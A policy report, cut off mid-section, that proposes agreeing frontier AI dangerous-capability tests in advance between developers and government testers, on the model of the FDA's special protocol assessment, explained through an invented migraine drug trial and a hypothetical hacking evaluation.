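# Agreeing frontier AI tests in advance, on the model of the FDA's special protocol assessment

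## Testing frontier AI models before release, and the proposal to agree the test in advance

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that develop them test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public, and government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom now test some of these models too. The tests that matter most for release come late because they need a finished or nearly finished model.

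A pre-agreed protocol would let part of that work happen earlier. It is a written agreement between a developer and a government tester on how the tester will test a model and what each result will mean. They make the agreement before training ends. The template is the special protocol assessment (SPA) used in American drug regulation. In an SPA, a sponsor (the company that develops a drug and runs its trials) asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to agree to the critical design elements of a study before it begins.

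### From pretraining to release

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge from a massive dataset, often a significant fraction of the useful text on the internet. During post-training, the developer specializes the model for a use, such as a helpful assistant, by fine-tuning it on smaller, selected datasets and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. Training typically lasts several months, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed scheme for regulating frontier models. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, intermediate versions that its staff can run and test.

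Before release, the developer also adds safeguards to stop users from using a dangerous capability. The model may refuse certain requests, a separate classifier may screen inputs and outputs, or the developer may restrict access to customers it has vetted.

Salvador counts all fine-tuning as part of training, so training can resume if a developer finds a fault during testing and fine-tunes the model again. He notes that any such change means repeating a large sample of the tests already done. In his usage, an agreement made "before training ends" is made before the developer settles on the version it means to release.

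Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities both during training and immediately after it. According to a technical report on capability assessments by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, the best time to test depends on several factors, including how much larger the new model is than the last and how easily the developer could reverse a release. Tests on checkpoints saved during training give early warning, but they cannot replace a test of the finished model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called predicting a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game". A checkpoint may also fail at tasks that the same model completes after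 post-training.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the tester defines an undesirable behaviour and then tries various techniques to get the model to produce it.

To test whether a model can hack, for example, the tester builds a small, isolated computer network, leaves a known weakness in one of the servers and hides a file there. The tester then tells the model to retrieve the file. Software called the test harness passes the model's commands to the network, returns the output and keeps a record. If the model retrieves the file, it has found and exploited the weakness. A full evaluation would repeat this on many networks of increasing difficulty, with several attempts at each.

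A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or another tool. Testers therefore put effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, has described the science of capability evaluation as underdeveloped, in part because nobody yet understands how later improvements in fine-tuning, tools and prompts will affect a model's performance. Because the score depends partly on how much effort goes into elicitation, a developer and a tester can run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores. An agreement that fixed only the passing score, and not the method, would leave much room for dispute over the result.

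### Who tests now, and where the time goes

Developers run their own tests and decide for themselves whether a model is ready. Many also bring in outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report on third-party assessments (2025) describes some evaluators who use different methods from the developer's, including attempts to get around safeguards. Others design tests in specialised domains where the developer lacks expertise or staff.

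The two most relevant government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI argues that independent evaluations can reveal more about a model's capabilities and risks than developers may find alone, and that developers can use the results to fix their safeguards. CAISI has announced that it will evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity risks before release, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to the newsletter article *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*.

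If a government tester begins work only when training is over, the finished model waits while the tester's staff obtain access, choose or build the tasks, and adapt the test harness to the model. It waits longer while they run the test and discuss with the developer how to interpret the scores and whether the safeguards suffice. Only running the test and reading the results require the finished model, so the staff could do most of the other work during training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) makes a modest version of this argument, that evaluators, including the government institutes, can prepare better if they know when training will be completed.

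A late start can shorten the test instead of delaying the release. Salvador cites a July 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. An agreed plan might protect the tester's time as well as the developer's if it also sets out how long the test will take.

### The proposal

Before training ends, the developer and the government tester would agree in writing on the test method (the tasks, the test harness and the amount of elicitation) and on the pass criteria, which are the results at which the model may be released, with or without conditions. The tester would run the agreed test once the model is finished. It could depart from the agreement only on grounds stated in it, much as the FDA may change a special protocol assessment agreement after testing begins only on narrow grounds.

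In the hacking example, the agreement might specify 40 networks and ten attempts at each (the numbers here are invented). If the model breaks into fewer than five networks, the developer may release it with its ordinary safeguards. If it breaks into between five and fifteen, only vetted security firms get access to its full abilities. If it breaks into more than fifteen, the developer holds it back until the safeguards have passed a separate test. Because both sides agree to these terms before they know the result, the developer has some assurance that the tester will not later decide that 40 networks were too few, and the tester has some assurance that the developer will not object to the limit of fifteen after seeing the scores.

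A pre-agreed protocol differs from a licence, which is legal permission to sell, granted by an authority that can refuse it. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two elements in what people usually mean by FDA-style regulation: the regulator requires a firm to run experiments on a product, and it can veto marketing depending on the results. A pre-agreed protocol creates neither the requirement nor the veto. It could be used within a licensing system, as the SPA is for drugs, or between a developer and a tester who deal with each other voluntarily. In the voluntary case, the tester has no veto and can make commitments only about its own conduct and conclusions.

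A published benchmark, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can run it on any model, and a score has no consequences unless somebody attaches them. A pre-agreed protocol could include a benchmark, but it would apply to a particular model and specify the test conditions and the consequences of each score.

The closest equivalent to a pre-agreed protocol is the developer's own safety policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set out when the developer will test and under what conditions it will halt development or deployment. But developers write these policies themselves and may update them as their understanding of the risks changes. Outsiders have limited say over the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)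 gave one developer's policy a score of 25% for third-party vetting of test protocols, because the policy provided for outside input only "as deemed appropriate". The reviewers wanted third parties to validate the protocols and confirm that the methods are sound. A pre-agreed protocol would go further, since the tester would have to agree to the method and the developer could not change it alone.

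### The FDA comparison

The comparison with drug regulation is older than today's frontier models. Andrew Tutt's law-review article "An FDA for Algorithms" appeared in 2017, and in 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell argued in *Wired* for FDA-style trials of algorithms. The comparison reached a wide audience at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, proposed "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh the risks of large-scale deployment against its benefits, in testimony that Carpenter quotes. At the same hearing, Altman asked for a new licensing agency and for specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, with independent experts confirming that it had met the stated thresholds. His suggestion included an early form of a pass criterion, though as a general standard for the industry.

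Two reports published in August 2024 developed the comparison differently. In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, set out a full approval process modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It would apply to models whose training uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations of computation, a total no model had reached when he wrote. The process has two major gates. Before training, the developer must obtain a Training Authorization, for which it submits the model's design, a training timeline, security arrangements and a forecast of the model's capabilities at successive checkpoints. If the model's capabilities fall outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its estimates, and in extreme cases the regulator may pause training.

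The second gate comes before deployment, and preparing for it resembles agreeing a protocol in advance. During training, the regulator and the developer draw up two documents together. The certification basis lists the requirements for release. Salvador wants these to be as specific and testable as the requirements for aircraft, such as the FAA rule that emergency lights stay on for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The certification plan describes the experiments the developer will use to show that it has met each requirement. By agreeing to the basis, the regulator implies that it considers a model that meets every requirement ready for release. After training, the developer runs the experiments, the regulator repeats a sample of them, and a board decides whether the model can be released.

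Salvador wants the planning done during training to save time, which is also the reason behind the proposal for a pre-agreed protocol. In drug development, planning and review take additional time, and the FDA may spend up to 30 days on an application before a trial phase can start. An AI training run of several months gives the parties time to plan while it is under way. But Salvador's documents are less firm than an SPA agreement. He expects the parties will probably finish them somewhat after training, because late checkpoints may reveal abilities that call for new requirements. For example, if a model turns out to navigate the internet by itself, the regulator might add a test of whether it respects websites' instructions to automated visitors. The plan may change again after test results come in, and the board may ask for further experiments at the final review. This flexibility suits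 a technology that can develop unexpected abilities, but it provides less certainty than a drug sponsor seeks from an SPA.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more doubtful about the analogy. The institute, a policy research group, called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It judged that FDA methods transfer best to particular applications of AI, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and works. It thought the problem might be intractable for the underlying general-purpose models, because nobody can identify in advance every harm to test for. That objection is serious for any scheme that treats a passed test as proof of general safety, but weaker against an agreement to test named capabilities, such as hacking. Passing would then clear the model only on those capabilities. Carpenter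 raised related doubts about how well AI's risks fit the drug model.

AI Now found much to admire in the FDA's position. A regulator has the most influence over a company when the company needs approval to market a product, and this need led drug companies to produce knowledge about their products that they would otherwise have had little reason to seek. In 2024, AI companies did not need equivalent approval to release a model.

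The comparison with FDA drug approval returned to American politics in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about AI-assisted hacking. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business on 6 May that the administration was studying an executive order that would let developers release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) and Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) both reported the remark. The administration did not adopt such a requirement. President Trump called off the signing of a first order later that month, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that the draft had left developers free to decline. He signed another order on 2 June, the Associated Press reported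 in Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, denied the same day that it amounted to an "FDA for AI" and wrote that it "expressly forbids" new licensing, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on NewsBusters, a conservative media site.

Calls for a mandatory check before release have continued. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the assessment protocol was shown to work, models would have to pass before being deployed in the US market. Marcus welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that developers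 should have to convince a federal regulator as drug companies do, which he said takes about $1 billion worth of work, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

### Existing forms of advance commitment

Nearly all of this debate is about the FDA's power to refuse a product. The FDA's narrower practice of agreeing a trial's design with the company beforehand has received little attention. The closest working examples in AI come from research methods.

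*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can fix a test protocol before the models it applies to are released. The paper addresses p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant, which a researcher using language models can do by switching between models and settings. After trying the method on 14 existing models from four developers, the researchers publicly registered their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. They then applied the protocol to six models released after that date, using the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test. The exercise was much simpler than a dangerous-capability evaluation, and no release depended on the outcome.

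*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI evaluations, would make such commitments easier to check. One of its questions is whether an evaluation's designers publicly registered their plan, including its scope, intended claims and rules for choosing tasks, before building the test.

Preregistration binds only the researchers who register, whereas an SPA agreement also commits a public agency towards a company. No known publication works out such an arrangement for frontier models. The nearest scheme is Salvador's, in which the requirements and test plan are drawn up jointly during training. The pre-agreed protocol is an extrapolation from drug regulation.

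## How the FDA's special protocol assessment works

Phase 1 trials check a new drug's safety and dosing in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, and phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in patients with the disease. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and their results are usually the main evidence in the sponsor's application for approval.

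A phase 3 trial can take years, and the sponsor has to choose its design and pay for it before knowing whether the drug works. If the FDA concludes afterwards that the trial measured the wrong outcome or followed patients for too short a time, the sponsor may have to run another.

Sponsors normally discuss their plans with the FDA before phase 3, but the agency's advice can change. *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*, a law-firm commentary (Valentine and Varond, 2016), traces the SPA to companies' complaints about such changes. Even when both sides had broadly agreed on a trial's design at a meeting, a new reviewer or new thinking in the FDA division responsible for the drug could lead to new requirements long after the trial had begun. Congress responded in 1997 with a procedure that can end in a written commitment by the agency.

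### An invented trial

Suppose a sponsor has developed a tablet to prevent migraine (the details here are invented). For phase 3, it plans to recruit adults who have 4 to 14 migraine days a month and randomly assign half to take 50 mg of the drug daily for 12 weeks and half to take a placebo. The primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeds, is the change in monthly migraine days from the month before treatment to the last four weeks of treatment.

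The sponsor hopes the drug will prevent one more migraine day a month than the placebo does. Patients vary a great deal, so it assumes a standard deviation of 4 days. It sets the significance level at 5%, which means accepting a 5% chance that the trial will report a difference when the drug does nothing. It also wants a 90% chance of detecting the one-day difference if that difference is real. The standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

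n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.282)² × 4² ÷ 1² ≈ 337

The values 1.96 and 1.282 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% significance level and the 90% chance of detection. The sponsor expects a tenth of the patients to drop out, so it raises the enrollment target to 375 per group, or 750 in all.

The FDA could dispute almost any of these choices. If the sponsor had assumed a difference of two days instead of one, the formula would have given 85 patients per group, and the trial would probably have missed a smaller but real benefit. Reviewers might also prefer a different endpoint, a longer treatment period or a second dose. The sponsor would much rather hear these objections before it recruits 750 people.

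### Preparing the request

*Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the FDA's guidance for sponsors, is the main account of the procedure. Before requesting an SPA for a phase 3 trial, the sponsor must normally hold an end-of-phase-2 meeting with the FDA division that will review the drug. At the meeting, the sponsor explains how the trial fits into its development plan, and the two sides identify the difficult points in the design. The FDA has sometimes accepted a request without a meeting when it already knew the background, for example when a company wanted to add a new use to an approved drug.

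The sponsor then submits the protocol, the written plan for the trial. Each request covers one protocol, so a sponsor planning two phase 3 trials must send two requests. The protocol must be complete and include the main parts of the statistical analysis. The sponsor also explains why it chose the dose and the endpoint, what it will compare the drug with, and how it will prevent bias and deal with missing data. If it plans to look at the results before the trial ends, it must say how much of the permitted 5% error rate it will allocate to that early look. Unfamiliar endpoints and unusual entry criteria need more supporting evidence.

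The sponsor submits questions for the agency along with the protocol. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a letter of commitments negotiated with the drug industry, calls for "a limited number of specific questions". One of its examples is whether the clinical endpoints are adequate to support a specific claim about what the drug does. The migraine sponsor might ask whether the change in monthly migraine days is an acceptable primary endpoint, whether it can justify testing only one dose, whether 12 weeks is long enough, and whether its treatment of missing data is sound. "Is this a good trial?" would be too general. The FDA answers the questions and raises any other important concerns its reviewers find.

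The sponsor has to do all this before the trial starts, because a trial already under way does not qualify. According to the FDA guidance, a clinical trial begins "when subject screening or enrollment begins". If the migraine sponsor has started checking volunteers against its entry criteria, it is too late to ask, even if nobody has taken the drug.

The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2002) advised sponsors to apply at least 90 days before the trial started. The current guidance, which replaced it in 2018, gives no number of days. It recommends applying early enough for the FDA to finish its assessment before the sponsor completes the protocol and sends it to ethics review boards. Valentine and Varond thought even 90 days was too short in practice, because of delays and the time negotiation can take.

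### The 45-day review

The director of the reviewing division first decides whether to accept the request. The director may decline it if it contains more than one protocol, lacks specific questions or enough background, or concerns a standard study that existing guidance describes adequately.

If the director accepts the request, the FDA aims to reply within 45 calendar days of receiving it, and to meet that deadline for 90% of requests. Reviewers concentrate on the critical features of the design and do not check the protocol line by line. They may contact the sponsor during the review about faults they find, and a quick correction can fit within the 45 days. But if the sponsor sends new questions, unrequested revisions or a long and complicated answer, the FDA will usually stop work on the original request. A revised protocol counts as a new request, with a new 45-day period.

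Some requests also take longer because the reviewers need advice from outside the division, perhaps from an FDA advisory committee of independent experts. The FDA then tells the sponsor about the delay within the first 45 days and aims to send its decision within 45 days after the consultation. A sponsor with an unusual trial could therefore wait several months for an answer.

If the FDA accepts the critical elements of the design, it ends the review by sending the sponsor a letter that records an SPA agreement. Otherwise it sends a "No Agreement" letter that gives the reasons and may also identify parts of the protocol that the agency accepts. The FDA's 2002 guidance told sponsors not to treat the agency's silence on a point as agreement, so a sponsor that cares about a particular feature should ask about it directly.

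The migraine sponsor submits its protocol on 1 March and receives a No Agreement letter on 15 April. The FDA accepts the endpoint, the dose and the number of patients, but objects to the plan for missing data, which assumes that patients who drop out keep the improvement they had at their last visit. The reviewers point out that people who stop taking the drug may go back to having as many migraines as before, so the plan could make the drug look better than it is.

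### What a sponsor can do after a refusal

The sponsor now has three options:

- **Start the trial without an agreement.** An SPA is voluntary, and the FDA will still review the results when the sponsor applies for approval. The sponsor gives up only the advance commitment. It might accept that risk if it thinks the objection is minor or if delay would be expensive.
- **Revise the protocol and reply in writing.** The FDA treats this as a resubmission and tries to complete the new review within 45 days. The sponsor should address the objections in the letter and not introduce new issues.
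- **Ask for a meeting.** The FDA classes this as a Type A meeting. If the two sides resolve their differences, the minutes can record the agreement before the formal letter arrives. They may also still disagree at the end.

A sponsor that believes the division is wrong can appeal to more senior officials, but it should first try to settle the matter with the division. Under the current goals letter, the FDA aims to answer 90% of such appeals within 30 days.

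The migraine sponsor chooses to revise, and on 1 May it submits a new analysis that assumes dropouts return to their original number of migraine days. The FDA sends its agreement on 15 June, and the sponsor starts screening patients on 1 July. The process has taken 15 weeks from the first submission, not counting the earlier meeting or the work of writing the protocol. SPAs may not shorten drug development overall, since a sponsor that skipped the procedure could have started screening in March.

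### What the agreement settles and what it leaves open

An SPA agreement covers the size of the trial and the critical elements of its design, such as entry criteria, dose, endpoints and planned analyses. It does not mean that the FDA has checked or accepted details irrelevant to approval, and it does not cover the sponsor's supporting background documents.

An SPA agreement does not commit the FDA to accept the later application for review or to approve the drug, even if the sponsor follows the protocol exactly. An application contains much more than one trial, and the FDA decides first whether it is complete enough to review and then whether the evidence as a whole meets the legal standard. The agreement also does not establish that one trial is enough. The sponsor should raise that question at the end-of-phase-2 meeting.

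Suppose the migraine trial finishes and the drug has prevented 0.8 more migraine days a month than the placebo. With the numbers above, a drug that did nothing would have about a 1% chance of showing a difference at least that large. This is below the 5% limit, so the trial has succeeded by the agreed standard. While the agreement stands, the FDA cannot then ask for a count of severe attacks instead, or for a limit of 0.5%. But it can still refuse approval if the drug damages some patients' livers and the agency judges that preventing 0.8 migraine days a month is not worth the risk.

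| Question about the migraine trial | Does the agreement settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is the change in monthly migraine days a suitable endpoint? | Yes |
| Are the entry criteria and the 50 mg dose acceptable? | Yes |
| Are 750 patients enough, and is 5% the right significance level? | Yes |
| Can the sponsor use its revised method for missing data? | Yes |
| Is one successful trial enough for approval? | No. The sponsor should discuss this at the end-of-phase-2 meeting. |
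| Is the application complete enough to review? | No. The FDA decides when it receives the application. |
| Do the benefits outweigh the side effects? | No. The FDA decides after reviewing all the evidence. |

The agreement constrains the sponsor too. If the probability had been 6%, the trial would have failed by the standard the sponsor itself proposed. The sponsor could still search the data for an endpoint with a better result, but it could not use the agreement to defend the new analysis.

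An SPA agreement is therefore a weaker commitment than the pre-agreed protocol for AI models outlined earlier, in which a particular result would clear a model for release. The FDA agrees in advance on how to measure whether a drug works, but decides later whether to approve it.

### The legal basis

The legal basis for the SPA is section 119 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Section 119(a) amended section 505(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main American law on medicines. The provisions are now in section 505(b)(5), but they appear in the FDA's 2002 guidance under their original number, 505(b)(4).

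Section 505(b)(5) requires the FDA to meet a sponsor that makes a reasonable written request to agree on the design and size of a trial. The FDA must put any agreement in writing and add it to the official record. The law originally covered clinical trials meant to provide the main evidence that a drug works. Congress extended it in 2010 to trials of biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. In 2013 Congress added animal studies of treatments that researchers cannot ethically or practically test for effectiveness in people, such as those for exposure to lethal chemical or radiological agents.

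The 45-day deadline comes from performance goals set under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), not from these provisions. Under PDUFA, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency negotiates the goals with the industry and renews them about every five years. It first set goals for SPAs in November 1997. The SPA goals are broader than the statute because they also cover animal studies of whether a drug causes cancer, and stability studies, which test how well a product keeps.

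The third layer is the guidance, which explains how the FDA interprets the law and the goals but binds no one, except where it repeats a legal requirement. Some parts of the procedure are therefore firmer than others. A sponsor can cite a statute if the FDA changes its mind about an agreed endpoint, but only a missed performance goal if the agency's letter arrives three weeks late.

### Changing an agreement after the trial begins

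Once testing has begun, the statute allows changes to an SPA agreement only if the sponsor consents in writing or the division's director decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since then that is crucial to judging whether the drug is safe or effective.

Changes that both sides agree to are usually meant to improve the trial. If the migraine sponsor has trouble finding patients, it might ask to admit people with up to 18 migraine days a month instead of 14. The FDA tries to review such requests within 45 days, though more complicated changes may take longer. If it accepts the change in writing, the amended agreement binds the division just as the original did.

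On the second ground, the FDA can act without the sponsor's consent, including by withdrawing the agreement, which it calls rescission. Its guidance gives several examples of a substantial scientific issue. New data may cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients, or safety concerns may emerge about the drug or others of the same type. Doctors may also change how they diagnose or treat the disease. Finally, the FDA may discover that the sponsor's request contained false statements or left out relevant facts in a way that undermines a critical part of the design or the protection of patients.

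The goals letter, as quoted in the FDA guidance, words the exception differently. The agency will not alter its view unless "public health concerns unrecognized at the time of protocol assessment" are evident. Both versions require something the FDA did not know when it agreed, so a new director could not withdraw an agreement under either version just because they would have preferred a different endpoint. But the guidance also lists "a reevaluation or improved understanding" of existing knowledge as a possible reason to question an agreement, and this can be hard to distinguish from a change of mind.

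After the FDA withdrew its agreement with the drug company Amarin, whose trial had already met its primary endpoint, Valentine and Varond objected that the examples in the 2016 draft guidance seemed to give the agency almost unlimited discretion. The final version kept the draft's three examples and added the one about false or missing information.

Before withdrawing an agreement, the division director must notify the sponsor in writing, explain why and offer a meeting where the sponsor can present its data. The FDA may also consult outside experts. If the director withdraws the agreement, the sponsor is entitled to a meeting about the scientific issue, even if it had one earlier, and can then appeal.

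The agreement stops binding the FDA if the sponsor departs from the protocol without the agency's consent, and the FDA need not show that the science has changed. For example, the migraine sponsor might replace its endpoint halfway through or start admitting patients outside the agreed limits. It would then be running a different trial from the one the FDA agreed to. The FDA will still consider the results and may approve the drug, but it can question the design as if there had been no agreement. It can also cite the departure as a reason to formally withdraw the agreement. Editorial corrections and small changes in how the sponsor runs the trial typically don't affect the agreement.

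### How often sponsors use it

According to the FDA guidance, the agency's drug centre issued more than 1,000 SPA agreements between the passage of the 1997 Act and the end of 2016, and withdrew less than 1% of them. The agency says withdrawals are rare because its reviews are careful and it considers withdrawal a serious step.

The figure probably slightly understates the risk that the FDA will withdraw its agreement with a sponsor whose trial succeeds. The guidance does not separate clinical trials from animal and stability studies. The FDA may also never have reconsidered many of the agreements, because it has little reason to revisit an endpoint if the drug failed to meet it or the sponsor abandoned the project. The withdrawal rate among successful phase 3 trials, which matters most to a sponsor, could be higher than 1%.

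More recent figures are for requests rather than agreements. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Special Protocol Assessment* (2020), the FDA estimated that its drug centre would receive about 108 requests a year and its centre for biological products about eight. It estimated that each request would take about 15 hours to prepare, including gathering the questions and supporting information. It also expected 189 advance notices a year from sponsors planning to seek an SPA for an animal cancer study, so such studies seem to account for much of the procedure's use.

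The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry on 2 December 2025, records that the agency had received few requests for special protocol assessments of clinical trials over the previous ten years and that the number was declining. Sponsors often had to resubmit, and many requests went through several rounds of review without an agreement, particularly when the sponsor was trying something new and there was too little data to support the design.

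The FDA presented these findings in response to the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines and had proposed extending SPAs to studies such as tests of whether shoppers understand a label. The agency replied that SPAs would probably be just as unhelpful there, because the companies requesting them would be trying something new. It added that an SPA helps only the sponsor that requests it, while the whole industry bears the cost. Both sides preferred general guidance from the FDA, which a law passed the previous month already required. FDA minutes of a later meeting record a tentative agreement on the issue.

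The agency was arguing against extra work for its staff, and the minutes don't give percentages for the decline or the resubmissions. Even so, the industry group accepted the alternative. The FDA's experience is discouraging for an AI version because most dangerous-capability evaluations are new and have little past data behind them. Developers and testers might struggle most to agree on the tests they most want to settle in advance.

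### Changes proposed in 2026

The rules for SPAs have changed little in recent years. In March 2026, the FDA's web page for its *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018) still listed the April 2018 version as final. The goals letter for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 keeps the 45-day reply and the requirement for an earlier meeting. The agency's authority to collect PDUFA fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page.

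On 14 August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on a proposed goals letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the letter includes a new process for "pivotal protocols". These cover studies intended to provide the main evidence that a drug works, so they largely overlap with the clinical trials eligible for an SPA. The sponsor would label its submission as a pivotal protocol, give the planned start date and list the critical questions it needs the FDA to answer before the study can begin. The FDA would then prioritize the protocol, following timelines in its internal manuals, which it would update by the end of fiscal year 2028.

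The process Arnold & Porter describe would give sponsors faster answers, but a faster answer does not commit the FDA to stand by it. According to FDA minutes, the agency presented its proposed changes at an April 2026 meeting as refinements of existing practice, not entirely new programmes. An independent assessment would later examine how well the FDA and sponsors had communicated about pivotal protocols. The plan is still a proposal, open for written comments until 16 October 2026.

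## What an agreed AI test protocol would have to specify

A developer and a government tester would have to settle most of the points in the migraine sponsor's protocol, from what they are testing to how they will analyse the results. But the tester couldn't count on the developer to ask for a demanding test. A drug sponsor wants to find an effect, so a trial that is too short or too small mainly hurts the sponsor. A developer facing a dangerous-capability evaluation usually hopes the model will fail the tasks, because a low score clears it for release, and a short test with clumsy tools makes a low score more likely.

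The table pairs the elements of the migraine trial with their nearest counterparts in a hacking test.

| Migraine trial | AI test | What the parties would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet's formulation and manufacture | Model version | Which version the tester examines, and how closely the released model must match it |
| No close equivalent | Safeguards on or off | Whether to test the unprotected model, the protected product or both |
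| The 50 mg dose | Elicitation effort | Who tries to improve the model's performance, by what techniques and for how long |
| How patients take the drug and record their migraines | Test harness | Which tools and what kind of memory the model gets |
| 12 weeks of treatment | Computation budget | How long the model may work on a task before the tester stops it |
| 750 patients | Number of tasks and attempts | How often the model tries each task, and whether one success is enough |
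| Adults with 4 to 14 migraine days a month | Task domains | Which kinds of hacking the tasks cover |
| Change in monthly migraine days | Scoring rules | What counts as success, and what counts as cheating |
| The placebo group | Human baselines | Which people attempt the same tasks, and under what conditions |
| The 5% significance level and the plan for missing data | Statistical analysis | How to express uncertainty and treat failed runs |
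| Changes to the protocol | Permitted deviations | Which changes the tester may make alone |

### The model and its safeguards

Under the FDA's rule for stability studies, the formulation, manufacturing process and packaging in the sponsor's request should not differ substantively from those of the product it will sell. A similar rule would be easy to apply to an AI model. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the tested version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and later show that it released the same file.

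To save time, the parties might prefer to start testing on an earlier version of the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) raised the possibility of doing most of the testing on "proxy" models that are available sooner and sufficiently similar to the one the developer will release, but it called what counts as "similar" an open scientific question. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an outside assessor who wants to replicate a developer's result may need a nearly identical version, while one using independent methods may only need a representative one. An agreement that allowed a proxy would need a final check, such as rerunning a tenth of the tasks on the finished model and comparing the scores.

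Safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. A model that refuses every request to hack would break into none of the 40 networks in the earlier example, even if it could break into 30 with its refusals switched off. UK AISI therefore asked developers for both the version they planned to release and a "helpful only" version without the usual training to refuse. It also wanted to be able to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions.

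A protocol for the hacking example would contain two tests. The tester would first measure the model's hacking ability with safeguards off. If the score was high enough to require protection, the tester would then switch the safeguards on and try to get around them.

### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation techniques, which include better prompts, access to a command line, and choosing the best of several generated answers, can change a score a great deal. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (UK AISI, 2025) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. An agreement that required only "reasonable elicitation" would leave the developer and the tester free to disagree about which techniques to use and how.

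They could instead agree on a list of techniques and a number of staff-weeks. The right amount of effort depends on whom the tester is imitating. For an inexperienced criminal, UK AISI recommends prompts that reflect that person's limited skill, perhaps taken from recordings of real novices using AI systems. A well-funded hacking group would justify more specialised work, including fine-tuning. In either case, the tester should develop its prompts on separate practice tasks, since tuning on the scored tasks can make the model look more capable than it is.

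The computation budget matters as much. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers often limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reported how raising this limit changed models' 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On narrow hacking tasks, the horizon for the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours at 50 million. In a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

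These results make it hard to set a computation budget months in advance. Until recently, extra computation rarely changed the result of a hacking test, because models got stuck early. UK AISI found that this began to change in November 2025, and its later work showed that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger budget. A limit that seems large enough when the parties sign could therefore be too small for the finished model.

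A rule for setting the computing budget would stay useful longer than a fixed number. The parties might agree that the tester will keep doubling the budget until another doubling adds no new successes, up to a maximum cost. UK AISI is developing something similar under the name "minimum informative budgets". Such a rule would also prevent waste, since more computation does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. If the score is still rising at the maximum cost, the tester has found only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the agreement would have to specify how to treat that result.

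### Attempts, tasks and analysis

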